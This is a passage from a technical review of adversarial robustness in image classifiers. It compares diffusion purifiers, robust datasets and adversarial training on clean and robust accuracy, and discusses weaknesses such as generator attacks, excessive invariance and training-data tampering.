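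A real attacker, however, may not know the noise. Liu and colleagues say their test is realistic if the attacker knows the random number generator's seed or initial state, which a careful defender would keep secret. They also found evidence that randomness gives real protection. When they attacked 128 known sets of noise at once, the classifier's loss rose much less than when they attacked a single known set. If no single perturbation works well against most draws, the attacker would still have difficulty even with a well-estimated gradient. However, they used a single-step attack and measured its effect on loss, not accuracy.

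Du and colleagues avoid the dispute by purifying each attacked image 50 times and classifying it from the average of the classifier's scores, which makes the result almost deterministic. The attack and the test then both concern the purifier's average behaviour, so Liu and Wei's objection largely no longer applies. DiffPure's 42.75% comes from this test, and a single purification gave 45.69%. Either the average behaviour is more robust than a single known draw, or 20 runs are too few to estimate its gradient well.

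Keeping a purifier's noise secret is not enough to make it safe, because an attacker may not need to know the noise. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made adversarial examples using a fast DDIM purifier with three denoising steps. They then tested these examples on eight other purifiers, without access to those purifiers or their noise: DiffPure, four other diffusion methods, JPEG compression and two simple filters. At a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet-style photographs, 80.4% of the attacks succeeded on average. However, the attacker knew the classifier behind the purifier, and the average includes the simple filters, which are weak defences.

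Fixed noise is therefore a fair test of how much the purifier itself contributes, but not of how often a deployed system with secret noise will fail. Averaged gradients are more appropriate for estimating that failure rate, provided that the attack uses enough runs. The risk also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If the system draws new noise each time, an attacker can keep submitting the same image until one draw produces the wrong label.

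### Realistic reconstructions

Some preserving defences use no randomness, which makes them easier to evaluate. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested learned image codecs, which are networks that reduce an image to a small file and then rebuild it. They distinguish distortion, the distance between the rebuilt image and the original, from realism, which is high when rebuilt images as a group are hard to tell from natural ones. A realistic codec may lose the exact texture of a tree's leaves and invent a plausible one.

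Two of the codecs, MRIC and CRDR, have an adjustable realism setting. The figures below are robust accuracy (%) on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier.

| Codec | 4/255, low realism | 4/255, high realism | 8/255, low realism | 8/255, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRIC | 26.68 | 39.00 | 12.20 | 21.10 |
| CRDR | 16.30 | 34.50 | 8.60 | 21.18 |

Higher realism also helped when the classifier was a vision transformer. Räber and colleagues tested whether the realistic codecs merely hid their gradients. One attack trained a second network to imitate the codec and used that network's gradients, and another used gradients from the same codec at a different realism setting. The realistic versions remained harder to attack, and they conclude that hidden gradients do not explain the robustness. However, their attacks usually took only ten steps, so the true robustness may be lower.

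These results seem to conflict with Liu and Wei's finding that closeness to the distribution of clean images does not predict robustness. However, Räber and colleagues changed the realism of a single codec, whereas Liu and Wei compared purifiers that also differed in how strongly they compressed the neighbourhood. Realism could improve robustness when compression is held constant, or raising the realism setting could also increase compression. Measuring the compression rate of MRIC at both settings would help decide between these explanations.

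### Where preserving and reshaping meet

Several recent purifiers no longer try to recover the original as closely as possible. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta et al., 2026) adds more noise than earlier methods and steers the result into a ring around the input, neither too close nor too far. Nguyen and colleagues reason that an attacked image sits near a decision boundary, so the classifier gets many nearby points wrong. NADD scored 44.23% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, 2.07 points above the previous best. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the extra noise helps by misleading attackers who rely on estimates from the diffusion model. In that case, the score would probably fall if the attacker knew the noise.

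Other purifiers are trained using a classifier. Liu and colleagues continued training diffusion models on perturbations chosen to make a classifier fail. This raised DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.93% to 55.76% under their stronger attack, which took 200 steps and averaged 20 runs. Their smaller model also became more robust against an attacker who knew the noise, so the gain didn't come only from randomness. But that model's FID rose from 3.196 to 5.190 (on a different scale from Liu and Wei's), so it modelled natural images slightly less well than before.

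*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to preserve how a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in hidden parts of an image, relates one patch to another. An attack disturbs these relations, and the method adjusts the input to restore them. Dou and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on four datasets. Their strongest versions also train the purifier with a classification loss, which rewards it for making images easy to classify as well as natural. They describe another method, IDC, that goes further by training a diffusion model to turn photographs into distinctive images that stand for the labels. IDC is a reshaping defence, but it uses the same kind of model as DiffPure.

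The compression rate also connects the two families of defences. A useful reshaping has to raise the ratio of the distance between classes to the size of the attack. A purifier that shrinks a typical perturbation to 0.231 of its size and leaves most purified images recognisable to the classifier appears to raise this ratio too, mainly by shrinking the attack rather than by moving the classes apart.

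Most purifiers preserve the manifold in the sense that their outputs still look like natural photographs. But they turn each image into a different picture, and preserving the manifold doesn't explain the protection they give. The distinction between preserving and reshaping still matters when two classes lie close together on the natural manifold, because a purifier that outputs only natural images has little room to separate them.

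## What each approach costs in clean accuracy

A reshaping defence has more freedom to move classes apart, but it may discard detail that the classifier needs. Minimax's generator, for example, blurred the feathers of birds. That hardly affects whether a classifier can tell birds from trucks, but it could make sparrows and finches much harder to distinguish. Most images a classifier receives are not attacks, so a defence that loses such detail could do more harm than good.

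### When accuracy and robustness have to conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave this objection its standard mathematical form in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, and Wu and colleagues later used that form in their proof about robust datasets. In this model, one strong feature equals the label $y$ 97% of the time, and each of 10,000 weak features has mean $0.04y$ and variance 1.

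Averaging the weak features gives about 99.997% clean accuracy, but only 0.003% robust accuracy if an attacker can shift each one by 0.08. The strong feature alone gives 97% with or without an attack.

No classifier can combine the two advantages. Consider inputs whose strong feature is −1 but whose weak features lean positive. Without an attack, these come almost entirely from class +1, from the 3% of its members whose strong feature is wrong. An attacker can produce inputs with exactly the same distribution by taking members of class −1 whose strong feature is right, which is 97% of that class, and adding 0.08 to each weak feature. Suppose a classifier labels a share $q$ of these ambiguous inputs +1, treats their mirror images in the same way, and gets all other clean inputs right. Then

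$$\text{clean accuracy} = 0.97 + 0.03q, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = 0.97\,(1-q)$$

The other 3% of attacked inputs look like ordinary members of the wrong class, so the classifier gets them wrong whatever $q$ is. Raising clean accuracy from 97% to 98% lowers robust accuracy from 97% to about 65%, and raising it to 99% lowers robust accuracy to 32%. More data or a larger network would not change this. Purification would not help either, because the attacked input is already a typical natural input of the other class, and a projection would leave it where it is. Wu and colleagues' ideal dataset, which makes the weak features constant, corresponds to $q = 0$. It loses about three points of clean accuracy, and in this model no defence can be as robust with a smaller loss.

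Whether that loss of clean accuracy is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If an attacker alters less than 3% of all inputs, overall accuracy increases with $q$. A defender who expects fewer attacks than that and weighs all errors equally should keep the fragile features.

The conflict also depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker can shift each feature by only 0.02, the average of the weak features still has a mean of $0.02y$ after the attack, twice its standard deviation of 0.01. The classifier that relies on this average then has 97.7% robust accuracy and 99.997% clean accuracy, both higher than the strong feature gives.

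### Whether photographs present the same conflict

Yang and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that common image datasets do not force this choice. They call a dataset $r$-separated if images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. If an attacker moves an image by less than $r$, it stays within $r$ of an image of its own class and more than $r$ from every image of any other class. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest natural image would therefore be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues found that four image datasets are separated in this way. The two classes in the plane example are also separated, by a distance of 2, and $\operatorname{sign}(x)$ classifies them correctly with or without a small attack.

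However, separation in a finite dataset is weaker evidence than it seems, because a sample from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would also be separated. Two inputs drawn from that model differ by random noise in 10,000 coordinates, and they will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of them, which is 50 times the budget of 0.08. A classifier could memorise the sample and be robust on it, but the conflict between accuracy and robustness would return on new inputs. That conflict depends on whether an attacker can make an image look like a typical new image of another class, which distances between stored images do not show.

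Human vision is better evidence, because people still recognise most photographs after a change of 8/255. The robust features in a photograph must therefore usually be enough to identify it. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment showed that CIFAR-10 also contains fragile patterns that help predict the label. Those patterns force a trade-off only where they carry information that the robust features lack, as they do for 3% of inputs in the model. That share is probably small for photographs, although it may be larger for tiny or blurred images and for classes that differ only in fine detail.

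Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, training may not find it. Su and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. Their fitted curve for the size of the $L_\infty$ change needed is

$$\text{distance} \approx 0.085 + 0.043 \ln(1 - \text{accuracy})$$

By this formula, fooling a network with 60% accuracy takes a change of about 0.046, and fooling one with 80% accuracy takes about 0.016. Su and colleagues suggest that greater sensitivity helps a network distinguish similar classes, such as breeds of dog, but also lets smaller perturbations fool it. The required change falls to zero at about 86% accuracy, which later networks have passed, so the formula cannot be a general law and only describes how networks had gained accuracy by 2018.

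### What reshaping has cost

For several defences on CIFAR-10, the table gives the difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between a classifier with the defence and a comparable one without it. The other figures are percentages of images labelled correctly, and perturbation budgets use the $L_\infty$ norm unless marked otherwise. C²R is compared with D⁴M, a distillation method not designed for robustness.

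| Defence | Clean, without defence | Clean, with defence | Cost | Robust accuracy | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 83.14 | not reported | unknown | unknown | – |
| Optimised robust dataset | 93.23 | 86.59 | 6.64 | 59.52 | $L_2$, 0.25 |
| Optimised robust dataset | 93.23 | 87.19 | 6.04 | 54.74 | 2/255 |
| Optimised robust dataset | 93.23 | 85.55 | 7.68 | 26.79 | 4/255 |
| C²R, 50 images per class | 69.81 | 64.73 | 5.08 | 22.49 | 2/255 |
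| MagNet | 90.6 | 86.8 | 3.8 | 0 | $L_2$, 0.45 on average |
| DDPM purifier, secret noise | 94.8 | 86.0 | 8.8 | 59.3 | 8/255 |
| DDPM purifier, known noise | 94.8 | 85.8 | 9.0 | 23.7 | 8/255 |

The objection applies most directly to Minimax, but how much Minimax reduces clean accuracy is unknown because Lindqvist and Izmailov report clean accuracy only for the undefended networks. Their attacks probably did not make images easier to classify, so Minimax's highest score under attack gives a rough lower limit on its clean accuracy. That score was 76.79% on CIFAR-10, which suggests a loss of at most about 6 points, compared with at most about 2 points on traffic signs and almost nothing on MNIST. These limits are rough because some scores come from versions that also used adversarial training, and each version could have a different clean accuracy.

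The evidence on robust datasets is better. Wu and colleagues found that a classifier fine-tuned on their altered images had clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 6 to 8 points lower than an ordinary classifier's, depending on the $L_\infty$ budget. Doubling the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered accuracy by less than two more points. In a repeat with ten random seeds, they report clean accuracy of 97.29% at 2/255, which is higher than the ordinary classifier's 93.23% and is probably a misprint for 87.29%.

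On MNIST, clean accuracy rose from 98.10% to 98.69% at a budget of 0.1. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it fell from 70.94% to 60.02% at 2/255. This is what we would expect if the objection were right, since telling 200 classes apart depends more on fine detail than recognising ten digits does. But three datasets are too few to establish the pattern, and they differ in more than the number of classes.

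These figures may also understate how much the altered images would reduce clean accuracy by themselves, because the classifier could have retained some features of natural detail that it learned in earlier training.

A larger loss of clean accuracy does not always bring more robustness. Wu and colleagues' stored adversarial examples made against a robust network gave very little protection, but fine-tuning on them at 2/255 still reduced clean accuracy to 86.06%, slightly below the result for their own dataset.

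### The extra cost of a small dataset

Robust distillation loses accuracy both by altering the data and by shrinking it. Wu and colleagues' results at 2/255 separate these effects fairly well. Their full-size dataset reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.23% to 87.19%, and a version with a tenth as many images reduced it to 83.26%. Robust accuracy was also lower with the smaller set.

For the much smaller datasets of Li and colleagues, compression causes most of the loss in clean accuracy. With ten images per class on CIFAR-10, C²R had 48.31% clean accuracy and D⁴M had 48.16%, so the robustness objective did not reduce it. With 50 images per class, C²R was about 5 points below D⁴M, a large loss compared with its small lead under AutoAttack.

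On TinyImageNet with 50 images per class, C²R had lower clean accuracy than D⁴M (27.53% compared with 42.89%) and lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 (4.53% compared with 10.49%). C²R had a small lead under PGD at 2/255. At least on this dataset, D⁴M would be the better choice for a defender worried about the strongest attack, even though it ignores robustness.

Li and colleagues also report a drop rate, which is the share of clean accuracy that an attack removes:

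$$\text{drop rate} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

A less accurate classifier can have a better drop rate. With one image per class on CIFAR-10, C²R had 35.04% clean accuracy and 23.84% robust accuracy under PGD at 2/255, a drop rate of 32%. With 50 images per class, the figures were 64.73% and 27.04%, a drop rate of 58%. The second classifier is more accurate both with and without an attack, but its drop rate is much worse. Clean and robust accuracy shown side by side are easier to interpret than the drop rate.

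### Preserving defences pay too

An exact projection onto the natural data manifold would leave every clean image unchanged, so clean accuracy would not fall. In practice, defences that aim to preserve the manifold also alter clean images, and the classifier then misclassifies some of them. MagNet reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.8 percentage points, and an informed attacker still defeated it completely.

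Diffusion purifiers have lowered clean accuracy more. In Liu and Wei's tests, the classifier was right on 94.8% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Adding a DDPM purifier lowered this to 86.0%, or 85.8% with the noise fixed. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 74.5% to between 67.2% and 68.5%, but they used only 200 images, so the exact loss is uncertain. Another of their ImageNet tests gave 73.6% for DDPM, which would be a loss of less than one point. The CMAP paper reports 90.27% clean accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, so the loss also depends on the diffusion model and classifier.

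Purifiers lose clean accuracy because they redraw every picture. Adding more noise and taking more reverse steps weakens an attack further, but also makes the new picture more likely to lose whatever identified the object. Liu and Wei note that clean accuracy drops substantially with a large number of steps. A purifier therefore has its own trade-off between accuracy and robustness, even though its outputs are meant to look natural.

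Some purifiers make a better exchange than others. With 100 reverse steps and fixed noise, Liu and Wei found the following on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Purifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 85.5 | 23.7 |
| DDIM | 87.5 | 10.9 |
| Reverse steps only | 87.2 | 34.9 |

Skipping the initial noise improved both figures compared with DDPM, so DDPM gave up some clean accuracy without gaining protection against an attacker who knows the noise. The noise may still help against an attacker who does not know it.

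On this evidence, clean accuracy gives no general reason to prefer preserving the manifold over reshaping it. The DDPM purifier lost more clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the robust datasets did, although it also faced attacks with a larger perturbation budget. A practical advantage of a purifier is that the defender can switch it off when attacks are unlikely and recover the classifier's full accuracy, whereas a classifier trained on altered images remains less accurate even then.

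### Keeping natural images among their neighbours

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on natural images. In *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation*, Mi, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens because it distorts the relations between those images. In an ordinary network's feature space, natural images of the same class form a cluster, but attacked images land far from their class's cluster. Adversarial training pulls each attacked image and its original together. They argue that this also moves the original away from its natural neighbours, which makes the classes harder to tell apart.

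They tested this with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in a network's output when an image is attacked. A weight $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty. For each value of $\beta$ from 1 to 6, they predicted the labels of test images from their nearest neighbours in the network's feature space, and the predictions became less accurate as $\beta$ increased. This fits their explanation but does not establish the cause. Nearest-neighbour accuracy measures how well the features separate the classes, so it would probably fall along with clean accuracy whatever the reason for the loss.

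Their remedy, TRAIN, trains an ordinary network alongside the robust one and uses it as a guide:

1. Measure the distance $d_{ij}$ between the features of each pair of images in a batch, where $d_{ij}$ is 1 minus their cosine similarity.
2. Subtract $\rho_j$, the distance from image $j$ to its nearest neighbour, and turn the results into probabilities that image $i$ is a neighbour of image $j$:

$$p_{i|j} = \frac{2 - (d_{ij} - \rho_j)}{\sum_{k \ne j} \big(2 - (d_{kj} - \rho_j)\big)}$$

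3. Compute the same probabilities for the robust network, and penalise it when they differ from those of the ordinary network.

Suppose the ordinary network places a photograph of a dog at a distance of 0.2 from another dog in the batch and 1.0 from a truck. Its neighbour probabilities are then 0.625 for the other dog and 0.375 for the truck. If the robust network puts both at a distance of 0.6, it gives each a probability of 0.5, and the penalty pushes it to bring the two dogs closer together. The robust network only has to match the relative closeness of the images, not the original distances.

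On CIFAR-100, adding TRAIN to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 58.61% to 67.47%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at a budget of about 8/255, rose from 25.94% to 28.95%. Mi and colleagues took the TRADES figures from another paper, which could have exaggerated the gain. But clean accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 56.50% to 65.28%, in a separate comparison in their own analysis. An ordinary network in that analysis scored 77.39%, so TRAIN recovered a little under half of the lost clean accuracy.

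The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where TRAIN raised TRADES's clean accuracy by 1.35 points, to 87.07%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.30 points, to 54.70%. Adding TRAIN to ECAS, a more recent method, raised clean accuracy by less than one point on both datasets.

In another experiment, Mi and colleagues let adversarial training also influence the ordinary network. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 62.10%, compared with 66.39% when the ordinary network learned from natural images alone and 60.44% for standard adversarial training. This supports the idea that attacked images disturb the natural relations, and suggests that the ordinary network has to stay free of adversarial examples to be a useful guide.

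In a sense, TRAIN combines the two approaches, because it trains on adversarial examples while preserving how natural images relate to one another. It added only about 3% to the training time of TRADES. Since it improved clean and robust accuracy together, at least part of the earlier loss in clean accuracy came from the training method and was not necessary for robustness.

### Recent progress on CIFAR-10

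Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, attributes part of the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to a network's last layer. An ordinary last layer multiplies the image's features $\mathbf{z}$ by a weight vector $\mathbf{w}_k$ for each class and picks the class with the largest result. The alternative stores a typical feature vector, or prototype, for each class and picks the class whose prototype is nearest. Wang argues that the ordinary layer reacts more strongly to small changes in the features, which helps it separate similar classes but also helps an attacker.

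In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average angle between an image's features and its class's weight vector was about 67°, so only 39% of the features' length contributes to the score. An attacker who shifts the features along the weight vector by 10% of their length can therefore alter the score by about 25%. In a network trained with prototypes, the angle was about 74°, and Wang's bound limits the corresponding change in distance to about 10%.

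This comparison is less informative than it looks, because a label flips when one class overtakes another, not when a single score changes by a large percentage. The two rules are also closer than they appear. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\|\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{w}_k\|^2 = \|\mathbf{z}\|^2 - 2\,\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{w}_k + \|\mathbf{w}_k\|^2$$

The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest prototype is the one with the largest $\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{w}_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{w}_k\|^2$. An ordinary last layer with a constant added to each score can compute exactly this. Any advantage of fixed prototypes must therefore come from how training shapes the features and prototypes, not from using distance itself. Consistent with this, when Wang added a simple distance rule to a strong ImageNet network, both clean and robust accuracy fell.

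Wang's full method mixes fixed prototypes with temporary ones, which it computes from the ordinary layer's predictions for the current batch of images. When Wang added it to four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points and robust accuracy at 8/255 rose by 1.6 to 5.6 points. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy hardly changed, while robust accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

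The best starting network, which Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, had 93.7% clean accuracy and 74.1% robust accuracy. Wang's method lowered clean accuracy to 91.9% and raised robust accuracy to 76.4%, the highest in the comparison. The robust figure is less certain than the clean one because the temporary prototypes can change abruptly when a guess changes, which makes gradients unreliable. Wang therefore attacked two smoother substitutes for the defence, added an attack that needs no gradients, and reported the lowest accuracy. A better attack on the complete method could still lower the robust figure.

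Progress in ordinary adversarial training is stronger evidence about the trade-off. In Mi and colleagues' comparison, standard adversarial training had 85.17% clean accuracy and 51.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues' network is about 8 points more accurate on clean images and 22 points more accurate under attack. Networks could not have improved so much on both measures if CIFAR-10 forced a steep trade-off between them.

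The network's 93.7% is also about one point below the 94.78% of the standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested. Making the network robust probably lowered its accuracy by more than that, because the strongest defences use very large networks, and some train on extra images from diffusion models. Both would also help an ordinary classifier, so a fair baseline would use the same network and images without adversarial training.

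## Whether reshaping introduces new vulnerabilities

A defence can resist the attacks it was built for and still create weaknesses elsewhere. Six weaknesses could affect reshaping defences, but most of the evidence for them comes from adversarial training and purification. Lindqvist and co-authors tried a few types of perturbation on AutoGAN and Minimax but did not otherwise test them for these weaknesses, so the risks for those two defences are inferred.

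### Attacks on the added network

AutoGAN and Minimax put a generator in front of the classifier, which gives an attacker a second network to exploit. The generator could make the whole system weaker than the classifier alone. For example, suppose the classifier withstands every change to its input of length up to 1. If the generator turns some change of length 0.3 into one of length 1.2, the original change may fool the system.

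Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, attacked two similar kinds of network. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes an image as a short latent vector and then decodes the vector into an image. A VAE-GAN is a VAE trained with a discriminator. In their most effective attack, they took the latent vector $\mathbf{z}_t$ of a target, such as a handwritten zero, and altered a different image $\mathbf{x}$ until its latent vector was almost the same:

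$$\min_{\mathbf{x}^*} \; \lambda\,\|\mathbf{x}^* - \mathbf{x}\|_2 + \|f_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}^*) - \mathbf{z}_t\|_2$$

The decoder receives only the latent vector, so it produces an image of a zero. Almost all of 100 attacked MNIST digits came out as zeros, as did about 85 of 100 attacked photographs of street numbers. On MNIST, random noise of the same size had no significant effect.

The changes were not always subtle. Their average $L_2$ length on MNIST was 2.96, compared with 2.25 for the attack that defeated MagNet, and two of the 12 attacked street numbers that Kos and colleagues displayed already looked like zeros. But an attacker on a defended classifier needs only a wrong label, which is easier to get than turning one digit into a convincing picture of another.

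One of their results shows that a generator can undo some attacks that are not aimed at it. When they attacked a classifier that used the latent vectors, they fooled it every time, but many of the decoded images did not become the target digit. Passing the attacked images through the VAE-GAN once before classifying them improved accuracy by 60% on average. This result fits the high scores of AutoGAN and Minimax in tests that probably ignored the generator.

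It is unclear how far these results apply to Minimax. The VAE-GAN reduced each 784-pixel MNIST digit to 50 numbers, so a small change to the image could replace the whole digit. Minimax's MNIST generator has 1,568 numbers at its narrowest point (32 feature maps of 7 by 7 values), twice the number of pixels in the image. This larger representation probably makes it harder to swap one digit for another, but easier for fine detail added by an attacker to pass through.

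Defences that preserve the manifold share this weakness, and researchers have demonstrated it in their case. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns against naively trusting defences such as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, given the attacks on generative models. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already fooled Defense-GAN on half of their attempts. Robust datasets avoid the problem because they add no network.

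### Ignoring changes that matter

If a map erases a detail that distinguishes two classes, the classifier may keep the old label even after an attacker has changed what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this excessive invariance. For an image $\mathbf{x}$ of class $c$, let $h$ be the label that people would give. The smallest change that turns the image into a member of another class is

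$$\epsilon^*(\mathbf{x}) = \min\big\{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\| : h(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) \text{ is a class other than } c\big\}$$

A classifier that keeps the label $c$ for every change up to some $\epsilon$ larger than this must be wrong about at least one image. A smaller $\epsilon$ can leave it vulnerable to larger changes that people would consider harmless, because the norm of a change does not measure how much it alters the meaning of an image.

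Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 MNIST digits automatically, moving each towards the most similar training image of another class. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand. They then asked 40 people to label a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of those altered by hand.

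One classifier comes with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of MNIST test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can alter its correct label. The proof is correct, but changes that large can turn one digit into another. The classifier kept the original label for 96% of the automatically altered digits, including many that people read as a different digit, so it agreed with people on only 63% of them. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%.

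Other robust classifiers also did worse than an undefended one. The figures below show how often each classifier agreed with people, counting only the altered digits to which people gave a new label. ABS and Binary-ABS are two versions of Schott and colleagues' defence, which models each class separately.

| Classifier | Up to 0.3 per pixel (%) | Up to 0.4 per pixel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33 | 51 |
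| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 0 | 16 |
| ABS | 14 | 18 |
| Binary-ABS | 0 | 8 |

The first column is based on few images, since only 21 of the 100 automatic attempts at 0.3 changed the label. Still, the results for Schott and colleagues' defence suggest that modelling natural data does not prevent excessive invariance. An exact projection would leave a digit unchanged once it had become a genuine member of another class, but an approximate one might return it to its original class.

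Ordinary test data can hide the problem. Suppose the true class is the sign of one value, always −0.5 or 0.5, and a second value of −1 or 1 happens to have the same sign throughout the dataset. A classifier that uses only the second value withstands any change smaller than 1, so it looks more robust than one that uses the first. But an attacker can change the true class by moving the first value from −0.5 to 0.1, and the classifier's output will not change. Tramèr and colleagues point to a similar feature in MNIST, where the number of bright pixels helps to predict the digit 8.

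Minimax's generator erased part of a handwritten 3, so it may also remove strokes an attacker adds to change the digit. The MNIST tests allowed changes of up to 0.4 per pixel for AutoGAN and 0.3 for Minimax. People gave new labels to some of the altered digits at both limits, so it isn't clear that a classifier should keep its label under every such change. FGSM does not try to change the true class, so the tests could not reveal this weakness.

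The risk of excess invariance is probably smaller for robust datasets, because their main CIFAR-10 tests used changes of at most 4/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. However, their MNIST experiments found some excess invariance even in networks trained against changes of less than 0.1.

A partial remedy was to rotate and shift the digits slightly during adversarial training, which discourages a network from relying on accidental features. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

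### Tampering with a shared dataset

A dishonest supplier could tamper with a shared dataset. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, studied an attacker who makes small changes to the training images but leaves the labels correct. The most harmful changes made the images easier to classify by strengthening their non-robust features.

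In the model with many weak features of mean $0.04y$, where $y$ is the label, suppose the person supplying the training data adds $0.08y$ to each weak feature, raising its mean to $0.12y$. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.08 can reduce this mean only to $0.04y$, so the weak features still appear useful under attack and the classifier learns to rely on them. At test time their mean is again $0.04y$, and an attacker with the same budget can reverse it to $-0.04y$. Training with a budget of 0.12 would remove the benefit of using these features, because it could reduce their raised mean to zero.

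More generally, Tao and colleagues prove that if tampering and later attacks each have a budget of $\epsilon$, a training budget of $2\epsilon$ is enough. Each altered training image is within $\epsilon$ of the original, and so is any attacked version of the original, so the two are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. A training attack with budget $2\epsilon$ therefore covers every change an attacker could make to the original.

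They tested this on CIFAR-10 with tampering of up to 8/255 and standard adversarial training. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training images | Training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8/255 | 82.17 | 46.99 |
| Tampered | 8/255 | 88.07 | 35.44 |
| Tampered | 14/255 | 80.00 | 48.63 |

The tampering raised clean accuracy, so a user who checked only that figure might think the data had improved. Robust accuracy also fell on three other datasets. The larger training budget restored robustness but lowered clean accuracy. Finding the right budget takes repeated training runs.

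The attacker needs to control much of the dataset. When 80% of the images were untouched, robust accuracy under PGD was 50.56%, almost the same as the 50.63% for entirely clean data. With 20% untouched, it was 43.66%. This reduces the threat to datasets assembled from many sources, but someone who builds a robust dataset controls every image in it.

Tao and colleagues tampered with ordinary datasets, not robust ones. Their remedy, adversarial training with a larger budget, would remove most of the benefit of a robust dataset, which is meant to spare its users adversarial training. A dishonest builder might not need a new technique, since models trained on the control dataset of Ilyas and colleagues already had high clean accuracy and almost no robustness.

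Users can detect a general loss of robustness by running AutoAttack on the finished classifier. This would not necessarily reveal a backdoor, which makes the classifier misbehave only when an image contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Tampering with training data could also affect a preserving defence, which depends on such data for both its generative model and its classifier.

### Other kinds of perturbation

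A defence designed for one norm may not work against another, because the norms allow different changes. On CIFAR-10, an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value by half its full range, about 16 times as much as the usual $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows. But changing every value by 8/255 would far exceed the $L_2$ budget.

Some robustness to $L_2$ attacks carries over to $L_\infty$ attacks because a small enough $L_\infty$ budget fits inside the $L_2$ budget. The network used to make Ilyas and colleagues' dataset had an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. An $L_\infty$ change of 2/255 has an $L_2$ length of at most 0.43, which is within that budget, but a change of 4/255 can have a length of 0.87. This may help explain why Wu and colleagues found that the dataset gave much less protection at 4/255 than at 2/255, although larger attacks normally succeed more often.

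Even within one norm, robustness may not extend far beyond the budget used in training. Tramèr and colleagues note that an MNIST network trained at a budget of 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4. They also cite three studies from 2019 in which greater robustness to one kind of noise reduced robustness to other small perturbations. Those results concern adversarial training, but most robust datasets also depend on a chosen norm and budget, so they could well have the same problem.

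On MNIST, Minimax scored well against both $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks, but the scores are little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who also targets the generator. Lindqvist and Izmailov trained and tested the versions with adversarial training on the same type of attack, so the results don't show whether robustness carries over to other types. They also describe setting up JSMA, an attack that changes the most influential pixels one after another, but report no results for it. Lindqvist and colleagues tested AutoGAN only against FGSM and random noise.

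Preserving defences have the same difficulty, as MagNet's failure against $L_1$ attacks showed. RBF-CNN may be an exception, because Nandy and colleagues report that it is robust under three norms.

### Defences that fail together

If several defences work in similar ways, an attack on one may defeat the others, as happened when Wang and colleagues used a fast DDIM purifier to attack eight other defences. They used the same ResNet-50 classifier throughout. They also limited perturbations to 4/255, because larger changes can damage an image so badly that any classifier would fail, whether or not the defences were similar.

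The average success rate of 80.4% covers the undefended classifier and the eight purifiers. The average is 79.5% for the eight purifiers alone and 72.6% for the five diffusion purifiers. The table compares the success rates of these attacks with those of two simpler versions.

| Target | Made on the classifier alone | Made through a mean filter | Made through fast DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 100.0 | 51.4 | 87.6 |
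| Mean filter | 31.4 | 100.0 | 94.2 |
| JPEG compression | 19.4 | 35.8 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 7.4 | 63.6 |
| Five diffusion purifiers, average | 9.6 | 16.7 | 72.6 |

Attacks made without a purifier rarely worked against DiffPure, so knowing the classifier does not alone explain the high success rate. Attacks made through DDIM also worked against weak filters, but those made through a mean filter rarely worked against diffusion purifiers.

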